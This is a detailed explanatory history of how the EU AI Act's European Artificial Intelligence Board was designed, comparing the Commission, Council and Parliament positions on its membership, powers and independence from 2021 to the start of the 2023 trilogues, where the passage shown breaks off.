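# How the European Artificial Intelligence Board was designed: the AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2024

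## The Commission's 2021 proposal: a Board chaired by the Commission

The European Artificial Intelligence Board helps EU member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under *Article 65*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it consists of one representative per member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes part as an observer. The AI Office, a service inside the European Commission, attends without a vote. The Board mainly gives advice, and its tasks under *Recital 149*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include issuing opinions and recommendations on how to implement the law.

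The Board took this form only after three years of negotiation. EU laws of this kind go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which starts with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, made up of national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then each work out a position. Negotiators from both meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to try to agree on one text. If they succeed, Parliament and Council each vote on it. A regulation that passes applies directly across the EU, as IRIS Merlin noted in *European Commission*, so national parliaments need not turn it into national law first.

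The Commission opened this process on 21 April 2021. In its version, the Commission itself would chair the Board.

### Why a law enforced by national authorities needs a common body

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product safety law. The provider of a high-risk AI system (usually the company that develops it) would ensure that it met the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, and could then sell it anywhere in the single market. Member states would handle enforcement after that point. Each would name a national supervisory authority to lead on the Act. Market surveillance authorities, which could be the same office, would check systems on the market and could order their correction or withdrawal.

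A single product could face enforcement by authorities in 27 countries. For example, one country's authority might accept a provider's evidence that its software for ranking job applicants is accurate, while a neighbouring country's authority orders the same software off the market.

In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Commission warned that a patchwork of national rules would hamper trade in AI systems and fail to protect people evenly. It therefore chose a regulation, which applies the same text in every member state. Enforcement could still differ, because each country was free to organise its own market surveillance and capacity would vary. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that supervision could take from 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on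 what each country already had. It included a "European coordination mechanism" among the measures that would strengthen enforcement.

Commission staff also looked for an existing EU body that could do the job. They found none that covered both safety and fundamental rights in every sector that uses AI, and concluded that the EU needed a new body.

### What Articles 56 to 58 provided

Three short articles of the proposal dealt with the Board. Under Article 56, its function was to "provide advice and assistance to the Commission". The advice was meant to promote cooperation between the national supervisory authorities and the Commission, common guidance on emerging issues, and consistent application of the law. The Commission was the formal recipient of the advice, though national authorities would benefit from it.

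Under Article 57, the Board's members were the national supervisory authorities, each represented by its head or an equivalent senior official, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Other national authorities could attend by invitation when a topic concerned them. The draft made financial supervisors the market surveillance authorities for AI in banks, and it relied on existing product authorities for AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the officials who would enforce the Act would therefore have had no seat of their own.

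The Commission's powers came in the same article:

- It would chair the Board.
- It would convene the meetings and prepare the agenda, in line with the Board's tasks and its rules of procedure.
- It would provide the administrative and analytical support.
- The Board would adopt its rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, but only "following the consent of the Commission".

The requirement that the Commission consent to the rules of procedure would have protected its other powers. National authorities that disliked the Commission's control of the agenda could have tried to loosen it through those rules, for instance by letting any five members add an item, but the Commission could have withheld its consent.

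It is unclear whether the Commission was also a member. In the memorandum, the Commission described a Board of representatives "from the Member States and the Commission", but Article 57(1), the operative provision, lists only the national supervisory authorities and the EDPS. The simple majority applied only to the rules of procedure, so the members would have had to use those rules to settle how to vote on everything else, including opinions.

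Under Article 58, the Board would collect and share expertise and help make administrative practice more uniform, including in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments where companies test new systems before sale. It would also issue opinions, recommendations or written contributions on the implementation of the Act, in particular on technical standards and guidance documents, including guidelines for setting fines. Other articles gave it two smaller tasks. It would receive annual reports from authorities that ran sandboxes, and it would discuss the member states' yearly accounts of their authorities' staff and money, which the Commission would pass on, and possibly make recommendations.

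The Board's role in the draft was only advisory. It could not investigate a company, fine anyone or overrule a national authority. The draft also did not require the Commission to consult the Board before adding to the list of high-risk systems, which was the most consequential change the Commission could make under the Act.

### The October 2021 presentation

Six months later the Commission explained the design to the national officials negotiating the text in the Council's working party on telecommunications. Its slides of 26 October 2021, by the Commission official Kilian Gross, mostly follow the articles. However, Gross (2021), in *Proposal for AI Act*, placed the Commission inside the Board's structure, next to the national authorities and the EDPS, as the memorandum had done and Article 57(1) had not. He also called the Commission the Board's "secretariat", a word that does not appear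 in Article 57. The word fairly summarised the support the Commission was to provide, but it also showed that the same institution would run the meetings, write the papers for them and receive the Board's advice.

The overview slide also showed an expert group beside the Board. According to a footnote, the proposal did not provide for this group, but the Commission intended to introduce it during implementation. Commission staff had earlier outlined such a group to support the Board and regularly review whether the high-risk list needed amending. Gross did not say who would sit on it or who would choose them. Because the group had no basis in the draft, member states could not amend its mandate as they could amend Articles 56 to 58. The group would have given the Commission a second source of expert advice, on terms that the legislators had not set.

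### The objection from the data protection authorities

By then, the first detailed criticism had come from the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body in which the heads of the national data protection authorities sit. The Commission had asked them for a formal opinion the day after it published the proposal. On 18 June, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they objected that the Commission would have a "predominant role" as a member and chair of the Board with a veto over its rules of procedure. They argued that a European body for AI had to be independent of political influence.

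They wanted the Board to be able to act on its own initiative instead of only assisting the Commission, and they asked the legislators to clarify its legal status. They also wanted it to be able to propose changes to the annexes that defined AI techniques and listed high-risk systems, and to have a right to be heard before the Commission amended either annex. For organisations active in more than half of the member states, they suggested that the Board might decide which single national authority would be responsible for enforcement on a given AI system.

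The EDPB and EDPS had a stake in the Board's design. In the same opinion, they recommended that member states appoint data protection authorities as the national supervisory authorities, which would have filled the Board with the EDPB's own members. Their argument for the right of initiative was also incomplete. They based it on the independence of the authorities that would make up the Board, but a few paragraphs earlier they had complained that the draft did not require those authorities to be independent, since Article 59 asked only for objectivity and impartiality. A more autonomous Board of government-controlled regulators would have been free of the Commission but still open to political influence. Their case for the right of initiative therefore works only if the legislators also accept their demand for independent authorities.

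On the facts of the draft, though, they were right. The chair, the agenda and the consent requirement are all in Article 57.

### Comparison with the European Data Protection Board

The EDPB is the natural comparison because the two boards had nearly the same membership (one senior official from a supervisory authority in each member state, plus the EDPS), though they differed in almost every other way.

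The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) made the EDPB a body of the Union with legal personality, so it can hold rights and duties and go to court in its own name. Its own chair represents it. The AI proposal established a Board in a single sentence, did not mention legal personality, and made the Commission the chair.

The European Parliament and Council also required the EDPB to act independently in its main tasks. The Commission may attend its meetings but has no vote, as the Slovak data protection authority explains in *European Data Protection Board*. Articles 56 to 58 of the Commission's AI Act proposal contained no equivalent guarantee.

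The proposed Board differed most from the EDPB in its role in disputes. The EDPB can settle disagreements between national data protection authorities with a binding decision, according to *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)* by CNIL, France's regulator. The EDPB's own page, *The European Data Protection Board*, specifies that this power covers cross-border cases in which the authorities have reached no consensus. Article 66 of the AI proposal covered a similar situation, in which one country restricts a system and another objects, but it left the decision to the Commission and gave the Board no part in the procedure.

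The Act's legal basis partly justifies this. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires independent authorities to control compliance with data protection rules. The AI Act rested mainly on Article 114, which covers the internal market, and relied on Article 16 only for its restrictions on police use of live biometric identification. The EDPB and EDPS insisted on independent control for those restrictions in particular. For the rest of the Act, the treaty did not require a body like the EDPB, so whether to create one was a policy choice.

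The Commission did not make that argument in its memorandum, however. It justified the Board as a way to achieve "smooth, effective and harmonised implementation" and presented the whole regulation as limited to the minimum necessary. Those reasons support having a Board, and perhaps keeping it small, but they don't explain why the Commission should chair it. Neither the memorandum's passage on governance nor the recital on the Board gives a reason for that. This is odd, because Commission staff, while weighing the policy options, had described the future Board as an independent EU body with a status similar to the EDPB's. One plausible explanation is that the Commission wanted to keep its adviser close because it would rule on contested national measures and update the high-risk list. The Commission did not state this motive, so it can only be inferred from the design.

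### A test case: an opinion the Commission does not want

Suppose that several national supervisory authorities think a new harmonised technical standard for hiring software is too weak on discrimination. If a provider follows the standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The authorities want the Board to adopt an opinion warning against reliance on the standard, but the Commission supports the standard and does not want the opinion.

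The authorities have a good argument on substance, because Article 58 expressly covers opinions on the use of harmonised standards. The Commission could not easily claim that the subject is outside the Board's remit.

The Commission convenes the Board's meetings and decides what goes on the draft agenda. The authorities can ask for an item and point out that the agenda is supposed to reflect the Board's tasks, but Article 57 does not entitle them to call a meeting or insist on the item. Any such right would have to come from the rules of procedure, which require the Commission's consent.

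If the national authorities got the item onto the agenda anyway, they would still need to draft an opinion. The proposal allowed the Board to set up sub-groups to examine specific questions, and the authorities could write the opinion in one of these with their own staff. The Commission's analysts were meant to support the Board, but they would be working for an institution that opposed the opinion.

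The Commission is weakest when the Board votes on the opinion. The Board has 28 members, made up of 27 national authorities and the EDPS, so 15 votes would carry the opinion if the rules of procedure provided for a simple majority. The Commission has no vote under Article 57(1), and even if it counted as a member, one vote in 29 would rarely decide the outcome. But months earlier, the Commission could have refused its consent to any rules that let a simple majority adopt opinions, and held out for two-thirds or consensus. The members could also have voted down rules they disliked, so neither side could impose a voting rule on the other.

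Even if the Board adopted the opinion, the draft did not oblige the Commission to follow it or to reply with reasons. The authorities would have gained a public statement backed by a majority of Europe's AI regulators, which might have embarrassed the Commission or worried companies but would have bound neither.

If the Commission blocked the opinion, the authorities could still act without the Board. Article 59 allowed national authorities to give guidance on the Act, so each of them could publish the same warning at home without the Commission's permission. If an authority found that a hiring system broke the rules and the provider failed to fix it, the authority could also ban the system from its national market. The ban would stand unless another member state or the Commission challenged it. If either did, the Commission would have nine months from notification of the ban to decide whether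 it was justified. If the Commission decided it was not, the country would have to withdraw the ban.

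## The Council's 2022 position: a Board run by the member states

Between May and December 2022, national governments in the Council rewrote the articles on the Board and took the chair away from the Commission. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, drafted the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held the post in late 2021, had redrafted only the opening articles and three annexes. France began redrafting the Board's articles in spring 2022, and the Czech Republic finished them that autumn.

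### The French draft of May 2022

The French Presidency circulated its version on 6 May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The text merged Articles 56 and 57 and removed most of the Commission's control. One of the member states' representatives would chair the Board. The Commission would attend without voting and lose its veto over the rules of procedure, which the representatives would adopt by a two-thirds majority.

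The membership also changed. In the 2021 proposal, each country's seat belonged to its national supervisory authority. The French draft instead let each member state designate a representative for three years, renewable once. This person needed the powers to coordinate the country's authorities but did not have to work for one of them. The Council issued a consolidated version under the same title on 15 June. One of its recitals allowed member states to send "any persons or public entities" with the right powers, so a ministry could have sent one of its own officials. The EDPS, a full member in the 2021 proposal, became an observer.

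France also wanted people from outside government on the Board. Eight independent experts would sit beside the 27 national representatives. Four would represent business (two for small firms and start-ups, two for large enterprises), two academia and two civil society. According to the cover note of the June version, the aim was a Board that better reflected the AI "ecosystem".

The experts would have held 8 of the 35 seats, enough to decide a close vote if they were allowed to vote. The French probably meant them to vote, since the draft made them members and expressly excluded only the Commission from voting. But the draft left the voting arrangements to the rules of procedure, which only the national representatives could adopt. Those representatives would also choose the experts.

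The Board would now advise the member states as well as the Commission, and it could issue opinions on its own initiative. The French draft thus met several demands that the EDPB and EDPS had made in 2021, but it took away the EDPS's vote.

National officials discussed the draft on 10 May. The Brussels news service Agence Europe described it in *French Presidency details structure and powers of future European Artificial Intelligence Committee*, but did not report which governments supported it.

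### The Czech debate over weak national enforcement

Shortly before it took over the Presidency in July 2022, the Czech Republic asked the other governments to choose between options on four open questions, including enforcement. In the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), it reported that some member states found the enforcement system too decentralised and feared that national authorities would lack the capacity and know-how to enforce the Act. Others wanted some flexibility for national law. The Presidency did not name the countries on either side.

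It offered four options, which governments could combine:

- Keep the existing arrangement, with enforcement mainly in national hands.
- Give national authorities more help, through EU testing facilities, a central pool of experts and an emergency procedure. Three member states could use the procedure to ask the Commission to redirect experts and facilities to an urgent case.
- Strengthen the Board, with a detailed list of tasks modelled on the EU's medical devices law.
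- Let the Commission investigate and enforce directly in exceptional circumstances, and only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

The governments debated these options on 5 July. The Czech Presidency later wrote, in the cover note to its third compromise text, that it had taken up the options with the widest support, but it did not say how many governments supported each one. The Council's final position included the testing facilities, the pool of experts and the stronger Board, but left out the emergency procedure and direct investigations by the Commission. The Council thus offered shared expertise to governments that doubted their own capacity to enforce the Act, but kept enforcement powers at national level. Cost may have been part of the reason, since the Presidency had warned that direct enforcement by the Commission would need its own budget and procedural safeguards.

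Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia thought this was too little. On 18 October 2022 they circulated an informal position paper, *Non-paper on AI governance and the wider context of governance*. They asked for a permanent mechanism, at the Board or the Commission, to help national authorities at short notice with technical assessments and questions of EU law. They also wanted continuous analysis of the systemic risks of AI, inspired by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system. They argued that this should be settled before the Council agreed its position, because governance structures tend to last and EU legislation would be hard to reopen later.

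They got part of what they wanted. The Czech Presidency's fourth compromise text, dated the next day, had the Board support cross-border investigations, particularly where AI might create systemic risks. It also obliged the Commission to set up the pool of experts if the Board asked for it. The non-paper probably came too late to cause these changes, but Slovakia had already made its views known by distributing a paper on AI governance in December 2021 and holding workshops on it in September 2022. Neither change created a permanent support mechanism, and the Board had no duty to analyse systemic risks continuously.

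### Why the experts lost their seats

The Czech Presidency's first draft, which national officials discussed on 20 July, dropped the eight experts. Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review...* that the Board would now include only representatives of the member states, with a permanent sub-group for outside expertise.

Neither the press reports on that text nor the Presidency's later cover notes explain why. The note on the final version says only that the Board's composition "has been specified". The July debate does not explain the change either, because the Presidency's options on governance did not cover who should sit on the Board. There is also no sign of a dispute over it. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*, drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv,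 says the Netherlands was the only vocal opponent at the July meeting. The Dutch complaint was about the definition of AI.

There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. The Czech drafts gave the Board a larger part in supporting enforcement, so the seats may no longer have suited its job. Experts representing large enterprises would have sat in a body that helped authorities investigate such companies. Governments may also have disliked sharing votes with people they could not instruct.

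In June, the recital on the Board described a body that would "reflect the various interests of the AI eco-system" and consist of national representatives and permanent experts. The Czech drafters deleted the reference to experts but kept the phrase about the ecosystem, which is still in Recital 149 of the final Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### What the general approach provided

The member states' ambassadors to the EU, meeting in the committee called Coreper, unanimously backed the Czech text on 18 November. A press release, *Council of EU* (2022), announced that ministers had adopted it on 6 December as the Council's general approach, its agreed position for the trilogues.

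Article 56 of the general approach kept most of the French structure: one representative per member state, three-year terms renewable once, a chair from among the representatives, and the EDPS as an observer. It also kept the requirement that two-thirds of the representatives, or 18 of 27, adopt the rules of procedure. These rules would set how the Board chose its chair, how long the chair served and how members voted on other matters. The Commission could no longer block the rules, though ten governments acting together could have.

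The general approach replaced the experts' seats with a standing subgroup, which the Board had to set up to advise it on all issues related to the Act's implementation. The Board would have to invite organisations representing AI providers and users, civil society, affected people, researchers and standards bodies, among others. This was a broader group than the French Presidency's eight experts, but it had less power, because its members would advise the Board without a vote. The French draft had also fixed the balance between business, academia and civil society, whereas the general approach set no proportions. Nothing in Article 56 would have stopped industry associations from far outnumbering consumer groups.

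Two more standing subgroups brought in national enforcers, one for market surveillance authorities and the other for notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems. This partly solved a problem in the 2021 proposal, which gave each country a single seat even if several of its authorities would enforce the Act. A financial supervisor or medical device authority could now work with its counterparts abroad through the subgroups, although its country still had only one vote on the Board. The general approach also dropped the requirement for a national supervisory authority, so member states no longer had to put one regulator in the lead.

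Article 58 gave the Board several tasks that were not in the Commission's proposal. It could:

- advise the Commission on changes to the high-risk list in Annex III, and on delegated and implementing acts (the secondary rules that the Commission adopts under the Act) during their preparation;
- contribute to the Commission's guidelines on applying the Act, or request new ones;
- assist market surveillance authorities and support cross-border investigations;
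- help to assess what training national staff needed;
- cooperate with EU bodies and expert groups in related fields, such as cybersecurity and consumer protection;
- advise the Commission on international AI matters.

The Council changed the "shall" that introduced this list in the 2021 proposal to "may", so the Board could decide which of these tasks to take up.

The Board could support a cross-border investigation only if the authorities concerned agreed. Suppose a company in one country sells credit-scoring software in six others, and the authorities there suspect the software discriminates. The Board could help them share evidence and coordinate their tests. But if the authority in the company's home country refused to take part, the Board could not compel it to join or investigate the company itself.

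Two further articles provided the technical help. Under Article 68a, the Commission would designate one or more EU testing facilities to give independent technical or scientific advice to the Board or market surveillance authorities on request. Article 68b provided for the pool of independent experts, who could advise national authorities, support cross-border investigations, and advise the Commission when it ruled on a contested national ban.

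The Commission would therefore have kept considerable influence over this help. It would have selected the experts, decided their number and set any fees member states paid for their advice. Fees could have discouraged the countries with the fewest specialists of their own, although the Commission would have had to consider every member state's need for effective access.

The Board's strongest new power was to make certain requests that the Commission would have to act on. At the Board's request, the Commission would have to provide for the pool of experts, issue guidelines under Article 58a, including on prohibited practices and the requirements for high-risk systems, and produce standard templates under Article 55. But the Council's text set no deadline for answering a request for guidelines, and the Commission would decide what went into them.

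### What "greater autonomy" meant

In its note to ministers, Coreper said the changes gave the Board "greater autonomy" and a stronger role. The French Presidency had used almost the same words in May. In both cases, this meant autonomy from the Commission. The Board could choose its own chair, write its own rules and decide for itself which subjects to issue opinions on.

In practice, the Board would still have relied on the Commission. Article 56 gave it no legal personality, so it could not have gone to court in its own name if the Commission ignored a request for guidelines. It would also have had no staff or budget of its own. The Commission would have provided administrative and analytical support, and its officials would probably have written many of the papers the Board discussed.

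The Commission would still convene the meetings and prepare the agenda, but at the chair's request and in line with the Board's rules. It would no longer have a veto over those rules, so 18 governments could adopt a rule that let members add agenda items, and the Commission would no longer fully control what was discussed.

The Board had less autonomy from national governments. Governments would choose the representatives, who could be "any persons belonging to public entities", a slightly narrower wording than the French one. Article 56 required the Board to work objectively and impartially, but it did not forbid representatives from taking instructions from their ministers. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted a body free of political influence, but the Council's design reduced the Commission's influence and probably increased the governments' influence.

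The Board's opinions also remained advisory, but governments were strengthening their control elsewhere in the text. For general-purpose AI, for example, the Commission would have to set out in an implementing act how the high-risk requirements applied. Coreper explained that this would let member states "keep the final say". National representatives vote on such acts in a separate committee, and the Board would only have advised the Commission while it was drafting them. Coreper did not present this control as a reason for keeping the Board advisory, but it helps to explain why governments that wanted more influence could accept a body with so few powers.

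### The hiring-software opinion under the Council's text

The authorities that want to warn against the weak standard for hiring software would find it easier under the Council's position than under the 2021 proposal, provided that their governments agree with them. The chair, a national representative, can require the Commission to convene a meeting. Article 58 expressly covers opinions on harmonised standards and lets the Board issue them on its own initiative, and an EU testing facility can supply technical evidence that does not come from the Commission's analysts. The Commission has no vote on the opinion and no veto over the voting rules. The main obstacle now lies with the member states. A regulator may be convinced that the standard permits discrimination, but if its country's representative comes from an economics ministry that wants to spare employers the cost of a stricter standard,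 the country may vote against the warning. If the opinion passes, the Commission can still disregard it without giving reasons. If a national authority bans a product that follows the standard, the Commission still rules on any dispute over the ban.

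## The Parliament's 2023 position: an independent AI Office instead of the Board

The European Parliament at first kept the Board proposed by the Commission and gave it more tasks. In November 2022, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act proposed replacing the Board with a separate EU body, the European Artificial Intelligence Office. Parliament adopted a weaker version of that design in June 2023. The EU never created this body, which has only its name in common with the Commission's current AI Office.

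### The April 2022 draft report: a stronger Board and a Commission that enforces

The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the AI Act. Their co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) of 20 April 2022 set out the points on which they "could easily agree". They wanted the Board to advise on changes to the high-risk list and to be a place for "arbitration of disputes" between national authorities.

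Several amendments gave the Board new work:

- Under a new Article 59a, the authority of the country where the provider or user of an AI system was established would lead a cross-border case. If authorities seriously disagreed, they would notify the Board, which would issue a recommendation within three months.
- Under Article 84, the Commission would review the high-risk list once a year, as in its own proposal, and also when the Board recommended it.
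- National authorities would report to the Board each year on serious incidents, prohibited practices and the fines they had issued.

"Arbitration" was a generous word for Article 59a, since the authorities could reject the Board's recommendation.

The draft report gave the binding powers to the Commission instead. Articles 68a to 68i, modelled on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), let it open proceedings on the Board's recommendation or on its own initiative. It could do so if an infringement was widespread, if a system put at least 45 million people at risk, or if national authorities in two or more countries had failed to act on a suspected infringement. In the explanatory statement, that last threshold was three countries. The Commission could then inspect premises without warning, request source code, impose fines and ban the system. The national authority would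 lose its right to investigate the company unless the Commission asked for its help.

The Council left even a narrower version of this idea out of its general approach.

### The governance compromises of November 2022 and February 2023

The co-rapporteurs changed course in November 2022, circulating compromise amendments that replaced the Board with an AI Office. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, which summarises a Euractiv report on the leaked text, describes the office as just short of a new EU agency. It would have its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would answer to Parliament and the Council. It would train national officials and give them technical expertise.

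The Office's main new power was to settle serious disputes between national authorities over which of them was competent to enforce the Act in a case. It would have had to issue a binding decision within three months. Suppose a company based in Ireland sells exam-grading software to schools in Germany and Austria, and each country's authority thinks another should handle the complaints. The Office could have decided which authority took the case, but that authority would still have decided whether the software broke the law. The EDPB and EDPS had suggested a similar power for the Board in 2021.

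On 24 February 2023 the co-rapporteurs circulated a revision that reduced the Office's role. Press reports linked the change to concerns about resources. The position Parliament adopted in June no longer let the Office make binding decisions, only "serve as a mediator" in serious disagreements. The Commission would make the binding decisions on contested national bans, as in its own proposal, but within three months instead of nine, or 60 days if the case involved a prohibited practice.

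The final drafting shows some signs of haste. Article 67 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a serious risk. Its fourth paragraph has the AI Office decide whether a national measure against such a system is justified, while the fifth describes the same decision as the Commission's. The fourth paragraph may be left over from a version in which the Office had more power. Under Article 66, other authorities have three months from notification of a ban to object, and the Commission's three months to decide start from the same notification, so an objection on the last day would leave the Commission no time.

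### Who would have run the Office

The two committees approved the new design on 11 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted LIBRE and IMCO's position on AI Act*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote covered the whole position on the Act, so it does not show how many members supported the Office itself.

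In the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), Article 56 made the Office "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a seat in Brussels and a secretariat. The Office could therefore have gone to court in its own name, which the Council's Board could not have done. Article 56a divided the Office into a management board, a secretariat under an executive director, and an advisory forum.

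National supervisory authorities would have controlled the management board. Under Article -57a (the minus sign marks an article inserted before Article 57), each country's authority would have had one representative and one vote. The Commission, the EDPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its Fundamental Rights Agency would each have had a seat but no vote. The board would have elected its chair and two deputies from among its voting members, so the Commission could not have chaired it. They would have been elected by simple majority for four-year terms, renewable once.

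The management board would adopt the budget and work programme, and appoint or remove the executive director. It would need two-thirds of its "members" to adopt its rules of procedure, but the drafters did not say whether this included the four members without a vote. If it did, the rules would need 21 of the 27 available votes, and seven authorities could block them. If only voting members counted, the rules would need 18 votes, and ten authorities could block them.

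This resembles the Council's Board, with one vote per country and a national chair, but different people would have voted. Governments could send a ministry official to the Council's Board, whereas Parliament reserved the seats for the supervisory authorities and, in Article 59, barred those authorities' members from taking instructions from anyone. This met the EDPB and EDPS's demand for independent authorities, on which their 2021 case for an autonomous Board depended.

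Article 57 applied the same ban on instructions to the executive director, who would answer to the management board and could be called to report to Parliament or the Council. The director's secretariat would draft the Office's opinions and its budget. In the Commission's and Council's designs, Commission staff would have provided the analytical support. If funded, the secretariat would therefore have been the largest practical difference between the Office and either version of the Board.

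The advisory forum would give outsiders a formal role. Article 58 required a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small firms and other companies, whereas the Council had set no proportions for its standing subgroup. The management board would appoint the members for two years, with extensions up to four. Europe's three standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) would have permanent seats. The forum would elect two co-chairs and meet at least four times a year. It could write opinions but would have no vote on the Office's decisions.

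### What the Office could do

Article 56b listed 19 tasks, most of them supportive. The Office would advise national authorities and the Commission, share expertise, help run a pool of experts and assist with regulatory sandboxes. It could issue opinions on its own initiative, including on technical standards, and recommend changes to the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk systems. The Commission would also have to consult it before making certain secondary rules, such as rules specifying which high-risk systems needed an outside assessment before sale.

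The Office's task to "monitor and ensure the effective and consistent application" of the Act sounds much stronger than its others. But the same sentence protected the tasks of the national authorities, and no other article allowed the Office to overrule them. When national authorities published their own guidance, they only had to take the Office's guidance into account.

Under Article 66a, the Office would have coordinated joint investigations, but national authorities would have kept the powers of investigation. A national authority that suspected a widespread infringement, or one affecting at least 45 million people in more than one country, would have had to inform the Office and could have asked its counterparts to investigate jointly. The 45 million threshold came from the 2022 draft report, which would have let the Commission take over cases that met it. Parliament kept the threshold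 but dropped the chapter on enforcement by the Commission.

The national authorities gained the power to make unannounced inspections, acquire samples of high-risk systems to reverse-engineer them and, once other methods had failed, examine the trained models. The Office could ask providers of high-risk systems for documents but could not demand the systems' automatic logs, which Article 23 reserved for national authorities and the Commission.

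The rule on lead authorities was a weak point. The adopted Article 59a gave the lead to the country "where the infringement took place", rather than where the company was established. This would have avoided sending every case to the few countries that host large technology companies. However, if software discriminated against job applicants in six countries, the infringement arguably took place in all six. Their authorities would have had to reach a consensus with the Office as mediator, and Parliament had removed the binding decision that could have broken a deadlock.

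### Foundation models

Foundation models, which can be used for many different tasks, gave Parliament a newer reason for a central body, because a single model can underlie thousands of products in every member state. In the recitals, printed in the Official Journal as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Parliament acknowledged that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. It wanted the models' developers to test for and reduce risks, check their data for bias and document their work for the companies that build on them, though it did not classify the models as high-risk.

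The Office would monitor the models and hold a regular dialogue with developers about their compliance with Article 28b, which contained the obligations. National authorities could attend these meetings. The Office would also:

- set guidelines on how much training counted as a "large training run";
- record and monitor the large training runs it knew of;
- publish an annual report on how foundation models were being developed and used, with policy options;
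- work with measurement and benchmarking authorities on ways to test the models.

These tasks would have made the Office the EU's main observer of foundation models, without the power to regulate them. Article 56b did not require developers to report their training runs, and it did not let the Office fine them or order changes to a model. Article 63 extended the EU's market surveillance rules to foundation models, leaving enforcement to national authorities. If the Office learned in one of its meetings that a developer had skipped its risk tests, it could have published an opinion or alerted a national authority, but it could not have ordered the tests.

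### The hiring-software opinion under the Parliament's text

The authorities that want to warn against the weak standard for hiring software would have their best chance under this design. They cast their own votes, so an economics ministry cannot instruct them to spare employers the cost of a stricter standard. Article 56b lets the management board request an opinion on an existing standard, and the secretariat, which does not work for the Commission, would draft it. The rules of procedure still determine how many votes the opinion needs. The standards organisations could argue against it in the advisory forum, where they have permanent seats, but they could not block it. The Commission could ignore the opinion, however, just as it could ignore one from either version of the Board. Although the Office has legal personality, it could not enforce the opinion in court, because the Commission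 has no legal duty to follow it. If one of the authorities then bans a product that follows the standard, the Commission still rules on any dispute, though it must do so within three months.

### Was a new EU body worth having?

Uneven national capacity was probably the best argument for an independent AI Office. Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, a commentary published after the June vote, noted that Germany was struggling to hire technical staff for new data science labs in its ministries. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain seemed well prepared to enforce the Act, though the commentary acknowledged that a proper assessment would need a more systematic study. If Germany was short of specialists, smaller countries could hardly expect to build full teams.

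The Council proposed a cheaper solution to limited national capacity, with a pool of experts and EU testing facilities, both set up by the Commission. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to share experts, but does not by itself require an independent body with legal personality. Independence matters more if the experts' findings might embarrass the Commission, for example when the experts criticise a standard it supports.

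Supporters also pointed to cross-border cases. Benifei and Tudorache had justified their 2022 enforcement chapter by citing problems "observed in other governance setups". They did not name these setups, but they may have meant the GDPR, under which one national authority leads most cross-border cases against a company and can hold up the other authorities. They first proposed letting the Commission step in when national authorities failed to act. The Office in Parliament's June position could only coordinate authorities willing to investigate, so on this point the final position was weaker than the first draft.

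The argument from consistency is stronger. A permanent staff could compare national decisions every week and notice when two countries were treating the same software differently, whereas a Board of senior officials meeting a few times a year would depend on others to tell them. Parliament's requirement of a single supervisory authority per country, with exceptions for areas such as finance and law enforcement, would also have helped. Brookings thought it would make coordination between countries easier, but warned that one regulator would oversee hiring algorithms while another oversaw human hiring decisions, and that the AI experts might know little about employment.

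Cost was the main objection. Competition Policy International, summarizing Euractiv's reporting, said that conservative members of Parliament had resisted an AI agency for budgetary reasons. Its second summary, *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*, adds that some member states had resisted it too. Supporters could reply that 27 countries would otherwise pay separately for much of the same expertise, and that the Commission's support for a Board would also cost money. But Article 56 provided only that the Office would be "adequately funded and staffed", without naming a sum or a source, so members worried about the budget had good reason to ask for more detail.

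Staffing was a related problem, because the Office would have recruited from the same small group of specialists as the national authorities. If it hired a small country's only two specialists, that country could become worse at enforcement. A central team still makes sense for foundation models, since the same model is available everywhere and 27 separate evaluations would waste scarce specialists' time. It makes less sense for inspecting a hospital's triage software, which requires staff who know the local language and health system.

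National authorities held every vote on the management board and kept all the powers of investigation, which could partly reassure governments that feared losing power to Brussels. But those authorities were supposed to be independent of their governments, so ministers would have had less influence over the Office than over the Board in the general approach. Under recital 76, the EU should also consider creating "an AI agency" if the Office proved insufficient, which governments that already thought the Office had too much power could read as a plan to centralise further.

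## The December 2023 compromise: a member-state Board beside a Commission AI Office

When the trilogues began in June 2023, the Council wanted a Board of government representatives and the Parliament wanted an independent EU office. The final Act provides for a Board very close to the one the Council wanted. It also provides for an AI Office within the Commission, an arrangement neither side had proposed in its negotiating position.

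### The trilogues from June to November

The three institutions held their first trilogue on 14 June, immediately after Parliament's vote, and set out their priorities. Spain took over the Council Presidency in July. In a note to national delegations dated 10 July, it reported that officials had provisionally agreed long passages on companies' duties but left some wording open. That wording depended on "higher-level issues", which the Presidency said included governance and foundation models.

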